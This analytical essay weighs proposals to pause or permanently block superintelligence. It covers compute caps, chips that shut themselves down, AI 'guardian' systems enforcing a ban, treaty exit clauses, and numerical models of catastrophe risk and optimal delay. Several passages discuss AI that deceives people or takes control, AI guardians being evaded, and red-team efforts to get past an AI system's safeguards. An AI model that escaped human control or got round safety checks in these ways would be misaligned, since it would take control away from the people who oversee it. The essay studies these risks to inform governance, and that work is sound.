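Barnett concludes that independent countries could not maintain a long pause on AI development. He compares the problem to tax havens. Governments have a strong shared interest in abolishing them, but the havens survive because each one profits from refusing to cooperate. A country that developed advanced AI alone might profit far more, and Barnett suggests that within a decade it could be richer than the rest of the world combined.

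He then argues that even a world government would have to watch ordinary people. Comparisons with the brain suggest that a training run of 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough for human-level AI, although nobody yet has algorithms efficient enough to do it with that much computation. Such a run cost around $1 million when he wrote. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and if that continued, the cost would fall to $1,000 within another 20 to 30 years. Raising the price of chips elevenfold would delay this by only about a decade. To stop progress in algorithms, the authorities would have to police research that people now regard as free speech.

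In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about surveillance. He wants to cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations and finished systems at 10²⁰ operations a second. He thinks governments could enforce the caps without "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance" because only a handful of companies make the chips. The chips could report how much they compute without revealing what they compute.

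Chips could also be designed to shut themselves down. In one version, each chip can do a limited amount of work before it stops and needs a regulator to renew its permission. This has an unusual advantage for an enforcement system, because if the regulator collapsed, the chips would stop working instead of becoming usable without limits. But chips wear out or become obsolete within years, and the block would then depend on whether anyone could make new ones without this restriction.

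Aguirre admits that the caps would weaken. As hardware improved, they would cover ever smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, in seven and a half years a run could achieve what a run at his cap does today with a thousandth of the computation. He accepts that governments might then have to regulate what AI systems can do rather than how much computation they use. Aguirre's caps could therefore work without mass surveillance for some years, but Barnett's argument applies to the decades after that.

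Barnett's figures for falling costs come from a world where thousands of companies are free to lower them. If innovation is easier to prevent than diffusion, as AI Impacts argues, a halt that began while chips were still scarce could greatly slow the fall in costs. It would probably not stop the fall completely, since people would still want faster computers for other purposes.

In the comments on Barnett's essay, a reader named Zach argued that governments would almost certainly give up a pause if it required a police state. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies and that totalitarian states had enormous influence in the last century. If Zach is right, a pause is less frightening, but a permanent block is also less likely. Both of them could be right, in which case a permanent block would need a police state that nobody would be willing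 to create.

### MIRI's reply on authoritarian risk

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concede that their proposed agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They argue that the present course creates more, because governments or companies could use advanced AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and oppression. They also intend the research restrictions to be narrow and the halt to be temporary.

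This reply is reasonable for a halt of a few decades. A government that inspects data centres and interviews several thousand researchers has much less power over its citizens than one with superintelligence. But the reply weakens as the halt goes on. Scher and colleagues say the research restrictions may eventually have to expand. If anyone could train advanced AI on a few ordinary computers, the authorities would have to watch far more than several thousand people. Barnett grants that the risk of AI enabling totalitarianism is a decent argument for preventing AI, but adds that building a totalitarian state to prevent it would be self-defeating.

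### An AI guardian

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny". This would be an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that had access to worldwide surveillance and controlled many robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and would help abolish disease and scarcity. Goertzel's design gives it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence.

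Goertzel intended the block to be temporary. The Nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, after people had time to understand what they were doing. If its designers left out the deadline, the Nanny could in principle stay in control indefinitely.

Bostrom suggests that an AI guardian, in the form of a superintelligent singleton, could enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in everyday life. People might live under any government they liked and notice the guardian only if they tried to build a rival.

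In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how such a system could avoid the weaknesses of human rulers. An institution run by AI could store an exact digital description of its goals, with enough copies to correct any errors. It could also keep copies of the original AI systems, which it could consult about new situations or use to restart any system that began to drift from those goals. The institution would therefore not depend on successors inheriting the founders' ideals. They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if the world's leading powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

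Copying protects well against independent losses. Suppose ten archives each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost in any year, and the institution replaces lost archives at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10⁻²⁰, and over a million years it is about one in 100 trillion. But if there is also a one in a million chance each year of an event that destroys every archive at once, such as a war among the guardians, the chance of lasting a million years falls to 37 per cent. A shared flaw in the guardians' design would be a similar danger, because restoring the original copy would also restore the flaw.

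Before *AGI and Lock-In* appeared, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in was one of the weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important in history. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied partly on Riedel's informal notes. *AGI and Lock-In* explains the mechanism in far more detail. It is still an argument about what would be technically possible, since nobody has run an institution of this kind for even a year. It also assumes that developers can make AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given.

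### Part of the explosion may come first

Goertzel's Nanny is more intelligent than any person, so in Chalmers's terms it is AI+. By the time it took charge, people would already have gone from AI to AI+, so it could block only the step to superintelligence. This would still be a permanent block if it held, because an intelligence explosion is complete only when it reaches superintelligence. But people who wanted a block because they feared losing control to machines would have to give control to a machine to get it.

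If the guardian had to be superintelligent, the explosion would already have happened. Bostrom's near-invisible enforcer is therefore an example of a lasting world order but not of a block, because it could prevent only a second explosion.

Human guardians avoid this problem, but their institutions decay. An AI guardian could last much longer, but starting it would be dangerous. Suppose a human ban has a constant 1 per cent chance of failing each year, while an AI guardian has a 20 per cent chance of going disastrously wrong when people switch it on and almost none afterwards. The ban's total risk reaches 20 per cent after about 22 years, so the guardian is safer over any longer period. If the guardian's initial risk is 90 per cent, the ban remains safer for about 230 years. The guardian is therefore safer over a long enough period, but only if its later risk is as low as assumed, which people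 would have no way to test beforehand.

### Could the guardian be narrower?

A guardian might not have to be good at everything, because AI systems can far surpass people at one task while being useless at others. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation to train as the language model GPT-4. A guardian that only looked for illegal training runs in power records, chip reports and satellite images might not need general intelligence either.

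Such a system could make a ban cheaper and more reliable, but it would detect only the kinds of AI project its designers had anticipated. If someone found a way to build AI without large data centres, the system might not detect it. Narrow systems can also have surprising weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur Go player won 14 of 15 games against a program stronger than any human professional, using a strategy that another computer program had found. Builders trying to evade a narrow guardian would have centuries to search for such a weakness.

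Engineers could keep updating the guardian, but the block would then depend on them and their employers, as well as on the people who replaced the guardian's chips and enforced its findings. Human institutions would again have to last forever. To do all this alone, the guardian would have to notice new methods, reason about what people intend, run factories and overcome resistance. A collection of narrow systems that could do all of these things would be very close to a general system.

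The most promising compromise is a guardian with only human-level general intelligence. Chalmers would call this AI rather than AI+, so the block would come after only the first step. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's proposal doesn't obviously need a more intelligent guardian, because its stability comes from copying and error correction rather than from outwitting everyone. A million such guardians could watch in shifts, and if they controlled almost all of the world's chips, no rival could build up much strength.

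Human-level guardians would still be capable of doing AI research, and on Chalmers's argument AI+ follows soon after AI unless something prevents it. The guardians would have to refuse to build anything better, including better guardians, even when a clever opponent seemed about to defeat them. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone creates systems able to automate AI research, so building these guardians would mean creating what their agreement is meant to prevent. With human-level guardians, less of the explosion would have to happen before the block began, but people would have to trust machines with this power before they had built anything more advanced.

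### Whether a permanent block is desirable

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe. Technological maturity is the point at which humanity's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum possible. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that either ends intelligent life from Earth prematurely or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. He includes stagnation because nearly all of what humanity might have achieved would be lost, even if people lived comfortably for millions of years. Barnett finds it paradoxical that people who care so much about existential risk would support a regime that might cause permanent stagnation.

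A permanent block on superintelligence would have this result if technological maturity were impossible without superintelligence, or if enforcing the block required stopping most of science. But if people could reach maturity more slowly with simpler tools, the block would only delay it.

Aguirre thinks people could have almost everything they want from AI without building superintelligence. He would allow systems that are highly capable, general or autonomous, but not all three at once beyond human level. Biologists could use such tools to cure diseases, though he admits this would take longer. He thinks the added benefits of superintelligence would not be worth the risk, because people could no more control it than a fern could control General Motors. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing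 it controls has ways of behaving.

If nobody could ever control superintelligence, no amount of waiting would make it safe under human control. But Ashby's law alone doesn't prove that control is impossible. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air, because it has to control only the temperature. People might also be able to ensure a few things they care about without understanding everything a superintelligence does. Aguirre himself says the mathematical results fall short of full proofs, and he hopes that some very carefully constructed system might be provably safe.

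Despite his essay's uncompromising tone, he doesn't argue for a strictly permanent block. He writes that people could still decide to go further, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion, and under his plan an international agency could raise the caps. Scher and colleagues also want a temporary halt. Bostrom's objection therefore counts against a permanent block, which neither plan includes.

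A simple comparison shows what someone who did propose it would have to believe. Let a future in which superintelligence goes well be worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a future without superintelligence *v*. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, never building superintelligence is better than building it when

*v* > 1 − *p*.

At a 10 per cent risk, a permanent block would be better only if life without superintelligence were worth more than 90 per cent as much as life with it (*v* above 0.9). At a 90 per cent risk, *v* would only have to be above 0.1. Aguirre's view of AI tools implies a high *v*, while Bostrom's view of stagnation implies a very low one. But if research could cut the risk from 90 per cent to 1 per cent, a block that people could lift would be worth more than a permanent one unless *v* were at least 0.99.

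Someone might still prefer a permanent block because they expect later generations to lift a temporary one too early. That fear could be justified, since one overconfident generation is enough to start an intelligence explosion. But a permanent block imposed today would also bind later people who understand AI far better than we do.

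## What would a long postponement gain and cost?

A long postponement would give people time to learn how to make superintelligence safe. It would also delay any benefits of superintelligence and leave the world exposed to other dangers for longer. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how fast research lowers the risk. In a simple example with steady research and little danger in waiting, the best delay is about 30 years. It drops to about ten years if we also count the people who would die of disease and old age while waiting.

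A block that eventually fails still changes the conditions in which an intelligence explosion happens. Suppose a treaty holds for 20 years and then collapses. The explosion that follows may begin in a different country, with far more chips and 20 more years of research on how to control AI. It could be much safer than the one the treaty prevented, or more dangerous.

### What one year, five years or several decades would be for

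In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), asks for a short delay, writing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He considers today's models well worth studying. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more reliably, align models with human values, understand what happens inside them and test them for longer.

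Amodei proposes speed limits on AI development instead of a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel published in November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes people can build it safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) reports that one limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Four 90-day waits would add up to about a year, if developers could not make up the time elsewhere. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

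Some critics think this is too much and others far too little. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposes an industry-wide slowdown because companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. The AI researcher David Krueger wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without much argument that careful work can make the risks very small. The complaint is fair, because a year or two is enough only if careful engineers can solve the remaining problems quickly.

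The AI Futures Project's five-year pause would come later in the process. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts. Until 2040, they would do safety research with the help of those systems, and inspectors would audit their data centres.

Scher and colleagues think a halt may need to last decades because nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Developers don't write a model's goals directly, and they can't reliably identify them from the billions of numbers that training produces. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares, who also want a very long halt, suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with alignment. The children would need a couple of decades to grow up before they could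 help.

Researchers would also have different systems to study under these plans. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, whereas the AI Futures Project would stop around that point or after it. If safety research needs very capable systems, ten years of it under the earlier halt could achieve less than one year under the later pause. But breaking the later pause would be more dangerous, because whoever broke it would be closer to superintelligence.

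### Gan's catastrophe probabilities

In Gan's model of a leading country and a follower six months behind, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If both pause but continue their safety research, it falls to 27 per cent with a 12-month pause, 7 per cent with 24 months and 2.3 per cent with 36 months.

All these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from everyone, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's programme. Gan also calculates what happens if the second country continues until it finishes too.

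| Course of action | Catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months without safety research | 71% | 96% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months with safety research | 7% | 79% |

If the follower carries on, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the risk only from 99 to 79 per cent. The follower goes through the same dangerous stages as the leader, and Gan assumes it learns about safety half as fast. If it learned as fast as the leader normally does, the risk after the leader's 12-month pause would be 62 per cent instead of 94.

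A year's pause by the leader also reduces the risk only slightly unless the leader uses it for safety research. The pause cuts the risk from 80 per cent to 29 with that research, but only to 71 per cent if the leader uses its chips to serve customers instead. In the model, delay helps only if it gives developers better methods or makes the follower less dangerous.

Gan presents the probabilities as illustrations, and they partly reflect his assumptions. The AI Futures Project judged that full-speed development by a single country carries a 75 per cent risk, and that strict safety rules would cut it to about 40 per cent. Gan adopts these figures and sets the speed of safety research so that a 12-month pause, at the normal level of safety effort, produces the same cut. We therefore can't use the model to find out whether a year of research would help that much. The results also depend on how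 long the dangerous period lasts. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a risk of 26 per cent instead of 7.

### What the world would lose by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he counts most of these deaths among the harms of delay. In a world of 8.2 billion people, 62 million deaths equal the expected deaths from an extra 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk. By this count, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers extinction risk by more than that.

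The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm of waiting. Superintelligence would not save everyone in its first year, because people would still have to make treatments and deliver them to billions of patients. Existing AI could also keep helping medical researchers during a halt. Amodei, who expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, would postpone that by perhaps a year or two.

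Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would mean giving up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. Bostrom adds that a pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

Waiting also exposes people for longer to nuclear war, engineered diseases and the misuse of existing AI. Superintelligence might reduce these dangers if it went well. But Scher and colleagues argue that humanity could probably survive the misuse of weaker AI and could not survive an AI system that took control. If they are right, many years of exposure to the smaller dangers could be safer than an early intelligence explosion.

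### Overhang and a faster restart

A pause can leave an overhang of unused chips, data or ideas that speeds up progress once the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps growing while research is paused, so the leader then needs less than the usual 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists.

| Length of pause | Time from restart to finish | How much later the leader finishes |
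|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | – |
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |
| 5 years | about 1 month | 43 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of development by only about five months. After a five-year pause, development that would have taken a year and a half takes about a month, which leaves hardly any time to notice a problem and respond.

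Gan's risk figures include no added risk from this speed, apart from the lost time for safety research. In his model, part of the danger comes from each step up in capability, however quickly developers take it. The rest comes from the time they spend with risky systems, which a fast restart shortens. Bostrom expects sudden advances to be riskier than steady ones because the world would have had no chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them. If he is right, Gan's figures for long pauses are too optimistic.

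Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting the stock of chips, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. If computing power grew by 5 per cent a year during a five-year pause and then returned to its old growth rate, Gan's formula implies that the leader would need 16.7 months to finish, almost as long as without a pause. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models. Gan treats the growth of computing power as fixed, but acknowledges that slower development could change how much companies invest. Algorithms could still improve during the pause, so it would have to cover research on them too.

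Alternatively, developers could restart gradually. After five years of doubling every six months, computing power would be about a thousand times greater, so they could resume at the old pace with a thousandth of it. Every developer would have to leave the rest idle or use it for other work, and somebody would have to enforce this, because any country that used its whole stock could finish the intelligence explosion within weeks.

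### Who would be in the lead afterwards

In Gan's scenario, a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. If it halved the rate at which the follower copies its ideas, it could pause for 15.2 months and keep its lead, and the risk of catastrophe would be 18 per cent instead of 29. Amodei wants the United States to slow down without letting China overtake it. According to The Indian Express, he supports limits on China's access to chips, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop rivals from copying a model by training on its answers.

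Slowing down in the wrong way can be worse than racing. One policy Gan tests makes the leader's researchers use a model from some months earlier, which resembles Amodei's proposed wait before new models can help build their successors. The rule lowers the risk of the leader's own programme from 75 to 68 per cent. But when Gan adds a follower that keeps racing, the rule raises the total risk from 80 to 87 per cent, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower almost catch up. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk has the same flaw and raises the total to 97 per cent.

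A slowdown spread over the whole period does much better. If the leader spends 5 per cent of its computing power on making AI more capable and 25 per cent on safety throughout, it keeps its lead and the total risk is 41 per cent. Amodei also hopes that other companies and eventually China will accept limits. If everyone waited, the follower could not catch up in this way.

How much the American lead matters depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. If a democratic government could, it would have good reason to fear a dictatorship building it first. If nobody could, the danger would be much the same whoever built it. Scher and colleagues are close to the second view and would give up the American lead in exchange for a halt.

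### Would it be harder to stop again?

A pause that comes too early could use up people's willingness to pause. Bostrom worries that if nothing bad happened, people would conclude the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would do more good. Even a failed campaign for a pause could discredit those who had warned of danger if no catastrophe followed.

A pause might also move AI development to places where it is harder to stop. Work could go underground or to less cautious countries. If governments exempted national security, development could pass to the armed forces, which are more secretive. In Bostrom's worst case, the pause lasts until ordinary computers can run superintelligence, and after that nobody can control who builds it.

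A pause could also make the next one easier. Governments that had paused once would already have inspectors, a register of chips and a direct line to their rivals, and they could keep them when development resumed. Bostrom grants that even an unsuccessful call for a pause might bring more money for safety research. The greater danger is probably that governments would stop the inspections as soon as the pause ended.

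### How long would the best delay be?

Suppose superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if people resumed development today. Research lowers this risk at a rate of 10 per cent a year, but each year of waiting carries a 0.1 per cent chance of some other catastrophe. For simplicity, suppose also that a successful restart ends both dangers.

Let *p* be the risk of restarting today, *g* the rate at which research lowers it, and μ the yearly risk of waiting. The chance of surviving a wait of *t* years and then a restart is

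*S*(*t*) = e^(−μ*t*) × (1 − *p* e^(−*gt*)).

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as research raises the chance of a safe restart by a larger proportion than waiting lowers the chance of getting that far. The two balance when

*g* *p* e^(−*gt*) / (1 − *p* e^(−*gt*)) = μ.

Solving for *t* gives the best delay:

*t*\* = ln(*p*(*g* + μ)/μ) / *g*.

With the numbers above, this is ln(20.2)/0.1, or about 30 years. By then the risk of restarting has fallen to about 1 per cent. Combined with the risk from 30 years of waiting, the total is 3.9 per cent.

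Most of the gain comes early. A two-year delay cuts the total risk from 20 per cent to 16.5, a five-year delay to 12.6 and a ten-year delay to 8.3. Any delay between 20 and 45 years keeps the total below 5 per cent, so the exact date matters little within that range. The risk rises slowly for delays longer than 30 years and reaches 9.5 per cent after a century.

| Change to the example | Best delay | Total risk at that delay |
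|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 3.9% |
| Risk of restarting today is 5% | 16 years | 2.6% |
| Risk of restarting today is 80% | 44 years | 5.2% |
| Research lowers the risk at 2% a year | 72 years | 11.4% |
| Research lowers the risk at 20% a year | 18 years | 2.3% |
| Waiting carries 0.01% a year | 53 years | 0.6% |
| Waiting carries 1% a year | 8 years | 16% |

Raising the initial risk from 5 to 80 per cent adds only 28 years to the best delay, while changing the two rates can lengthen or shorten it by several decades. If waiting carried a risk of 2.5 per cent a year or more, it would be best not to wait.

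People disagree about whether to delay for one or two years or for several decades, largely because they expect safety research to progress at different speeds. Those who favour decades generally expect it to be slow. Amodei's "greatly reduce" might mean that a two-year delay would halve the risk, which would require research to lower it at a rate of about 35 per cent a year. Gan assumes much faster progress, with a year of ordinary safety research removing 64 per cent of the remaining risk. At that speed, the best delay in the example would be about five years.

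An overhang of chips built up during the delay would cancel some of the progress made by research. If the growing stock raised the risk of restarting by 5 per cent a year, that risk would fall by only 5 per cent a year overall. The best delay would then be 46 years, with a total risk of 6.4 per cent. If the overhang raised the risk of restarting as fast as research lowered it, waiting would only increase the total risk.

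Researchers might also run out of useful ideas. If they stopped making progress after ten years, there would be no reason to wait any longer, and the total risk would stay at about 8 per cent.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also weighs the risk of waiting against the risk of deploying advanced AI. It concludes that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more.

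### Bostrom's case for a shorter delay

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because we will all die of something if we wait long enough. The question is then how much risk the patient should accept and when to operate.

He begins with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

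(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97 per cent is acceptable. This figure depends on the very long lives. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then considers letting people wait while research makes superintelligence safer. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. It is longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. Very fast research favours an early launch because it quickly removes most of the danger, and very slow research does too because people would die waiting for small improvements.

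His results differ from the 30-year example mainly because he counts ordinary deaths. If people have an average of 40 years left to live and the death rate is constant, 2.5 per cent of them die each year. If we replace the example's 0.1 per cent with that figure and value extra years of life as he does, the best delay falls from 30 years to a few months.

In Bostrom's analysis, the best delay is generally longer if people care less about the distant future, because they put less weight on the centuries they might gain. The same is true if they value each additional year of life less than the one before. The best delay is shorter if they expect life after superintelligence to be much better. The best date for the old and the sick is earlier than for the young and healthy, so giving priority to the worst off also favours a shorter delay.

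The value of a pause also depends on its timing. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once people have a system capable enough to become superintelligent but have not yet fully deployed it. By studying the real system, researchers could make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year, before slowing down. He therefore often recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing there for some months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would not fix the length in advance, because developers should launch sooner if the system keeps passing safety tests and later if it keeps failing them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarizes the advice as pausing near the very end, if at all, and notes that this is risky.

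### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom favours haste in many of his scenarios, but he also recommends a pause in most of them. He warns that his results are not policy advice, because nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives.

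A deeper objection is that the paper leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. Later generations would still be born if people died during a delay, but not if superintelligence killed everyone. Someone who gives equal weight to future people should therefore care much more about extinction than about a few decades of ordinary deaths, and would get an answer closer to the 30-year example. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for this reason.

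*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't claim to settle the question. The version posted to an online forum explains that an analysis of the risk to humanity's future was also planned but set aside for length. A reply in the comments, apparently from the paper's author, says he would not endorse the paper's point of view all things considered. In defence of that point of view, governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

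Medicine might also make great progress without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people expected the death rate from ageing to fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because most people alive today would live to benefit from it. He does not estimate how likely such progress is, although existing AI could make it more likely.

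The constant death rate is a weakness even if we accept his point of view. At 2.5 per cent a year, about 205 million people would die in the first year of a delay, more than three times the 62 million implied by his figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so most of their deaths lie decades ahead, but the constant rate moves many of them into the next few years. It therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With the actual rate of about 0.76 per cent, the best delay in the example would be about ten years, or somewhat less if we allow for today's population ageing.

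## When and how should a postponement end?

A postponement should end when there is good evidence that people can build superintelligence safely. It should end gradually, so that people can stop again if something goes wrong. Nobody can know the right date in advance, because it depends on how fast safety research progresses. But "good evidence" is hard to define in a treaty, and the treaty may collapse if governments wait too long for that evidence.

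### Planned and unplanned ends

If the end is planned, governments decide together to restart and keep their inspectors in place. They could raise the limit on training runs from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁵, then test the resulting systems before going on to 10²⁶. Nobody would have to rush to catch up, because everyone would restart at the same time.

If one party breaks the agreement, it restarts in secret, and its rivals then rush to restart with no agreed limits. An early breach would also cut short the safety research, which accounts for most of the benefit of a pause in Gan's simulation.

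An expiry date at least gives everyone warning, including AI companies. Finke points out that companies confident that the postponement will expire would use the time before then to prepare for a burst of development. They could order chips and finish their training code, then start at full speed the day it ends, whether or not anybody had solved the safety problems.

A halt can also break down without anybody deciding to end it. Inspectors might lose their funding, or better algorithms might let people train dangerous systems on clusters too small to find. Governments might not know that development had restarted, so they would have little chance of slowing it down. By then, though, researchers might at least have had decades to work on safety.

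### Conditions for relaxing a halt

Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used to train AI. He asks what conditions should allow the parties to raise the cap, and judges each condition by four tests, listed here from most to least important. Accuracy means that the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it without making AI safer. Preservation of sovereignty means that a country has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI. Verifiability means that all parties can tell whether the condition holds. Precedent means that similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

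| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
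| Conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

(For an agreement with no condition, his text calls the precedent low, while his table calls it medium.)

Even an agreement with no condition could end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent. A country may also be able to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change is that a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But the convention requires a change that the parties did not foresee, and Finke already describes this one in his paper.

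A long period without AI-related incidents might suggest that the danger had fallen, since people would keep using existing systems during the halt. One database lists 370 incidents for 2025 and attributes 211 to malicious actors. But anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could stage an incident. More importantly, the systems that governments fear most would not exist yet, so governments could learn little about them from a clean record. Finke makes this point too, so his grade of "medium" for this measure's accuracy seems generous.

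A joint global project would reduce the pressure to race, but its managers would still have to decide when it was safe to proceed. If the halt could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates high for accuracy. It covers safety research as well as society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. A council of experts could judge it by estimating how likely catastrophe would be over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments could then end the halt once ending it would add little danger. (Finke's sentence reverses this comparison, evidently by mistake.) Governments might still reject the council's estimates if they were more or less cautious than its members.

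The council could instead require solutions to specific technical problems, such as proving that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs. Practical tests would be easier to pass but less reliable. Finke describes a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's safeguards, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people found such a method within five days. If governments had relaxed a halt because of the first test, they would have acted too early.

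Because good conditions for ending a halt are hard to write, governments could impose the halt first and specify the conditions later. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer offers a partial precedent. Its members promised in 1985 to study the problem and agreed on binding cuts two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would apply the restrictions on AI from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

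### Five years, with a way out

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties couldn't agree on them by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. Requiring the parties' consent should prevent conditions that are too lax or too strict. But a government that wants to race could easily reject every proposal until the agreement runs out. To avoid deadlock, Finke suggests that the consent of only some parties could be enough.

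Any party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives this period from how quickly an outsider could build a data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has now bought enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is just starting to build a site for them. The members need time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest that a leading site has been completed so far is about four, so he chooses four.

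With a four-month notice period, a member that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free of the limit by the time the site was ready. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a year's notice, so the member might have to wait eight months longer while the outsider trained its system. Even four months would be too long if the member discovered the construction late. But if the members could monitor or restrict the outsider's chips, they could accept a longer notice period.

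Whether the extra members that an exit clause attracts are worth the risk of losing them later depends on how long the halt must last. Suppose a clause raises the chance of reaching an agreement from 30 to 60 per cent, but adds one percentage point to the yearly risk that the agreement ends. For a five-year halt, the clause is well worth having because the added risk comes to only about 5 per cent. Over a century, the added risk cuts the agreement's chance of surviving by 63 per cent, which more than cancels the benefit. The two effects balance at

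ln 2 / 0.01 ≈ 69 years.

An exit clause helps only once, when governments sign, but it adds risk every year the agreement lasts. A clause that makes sense for a postponement could therefore be a mistake in a permanent ban.

Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that treaty is a poor example because any party could end it by giving notice once its minimum term was over, as Japan did. It better supports setting a minimum term during which nobody may leave.

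### Waiting for consensus

Scher and colleagues would end their halt based on evidence rather than on a set date. Finke reports that their conditions include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. The halt would continue by default until these conditions are met.

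In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition concerns whether people accept the risk rather than how large it is, so a government could convince every scientist and still lack the consent of the people it was putting in danger.

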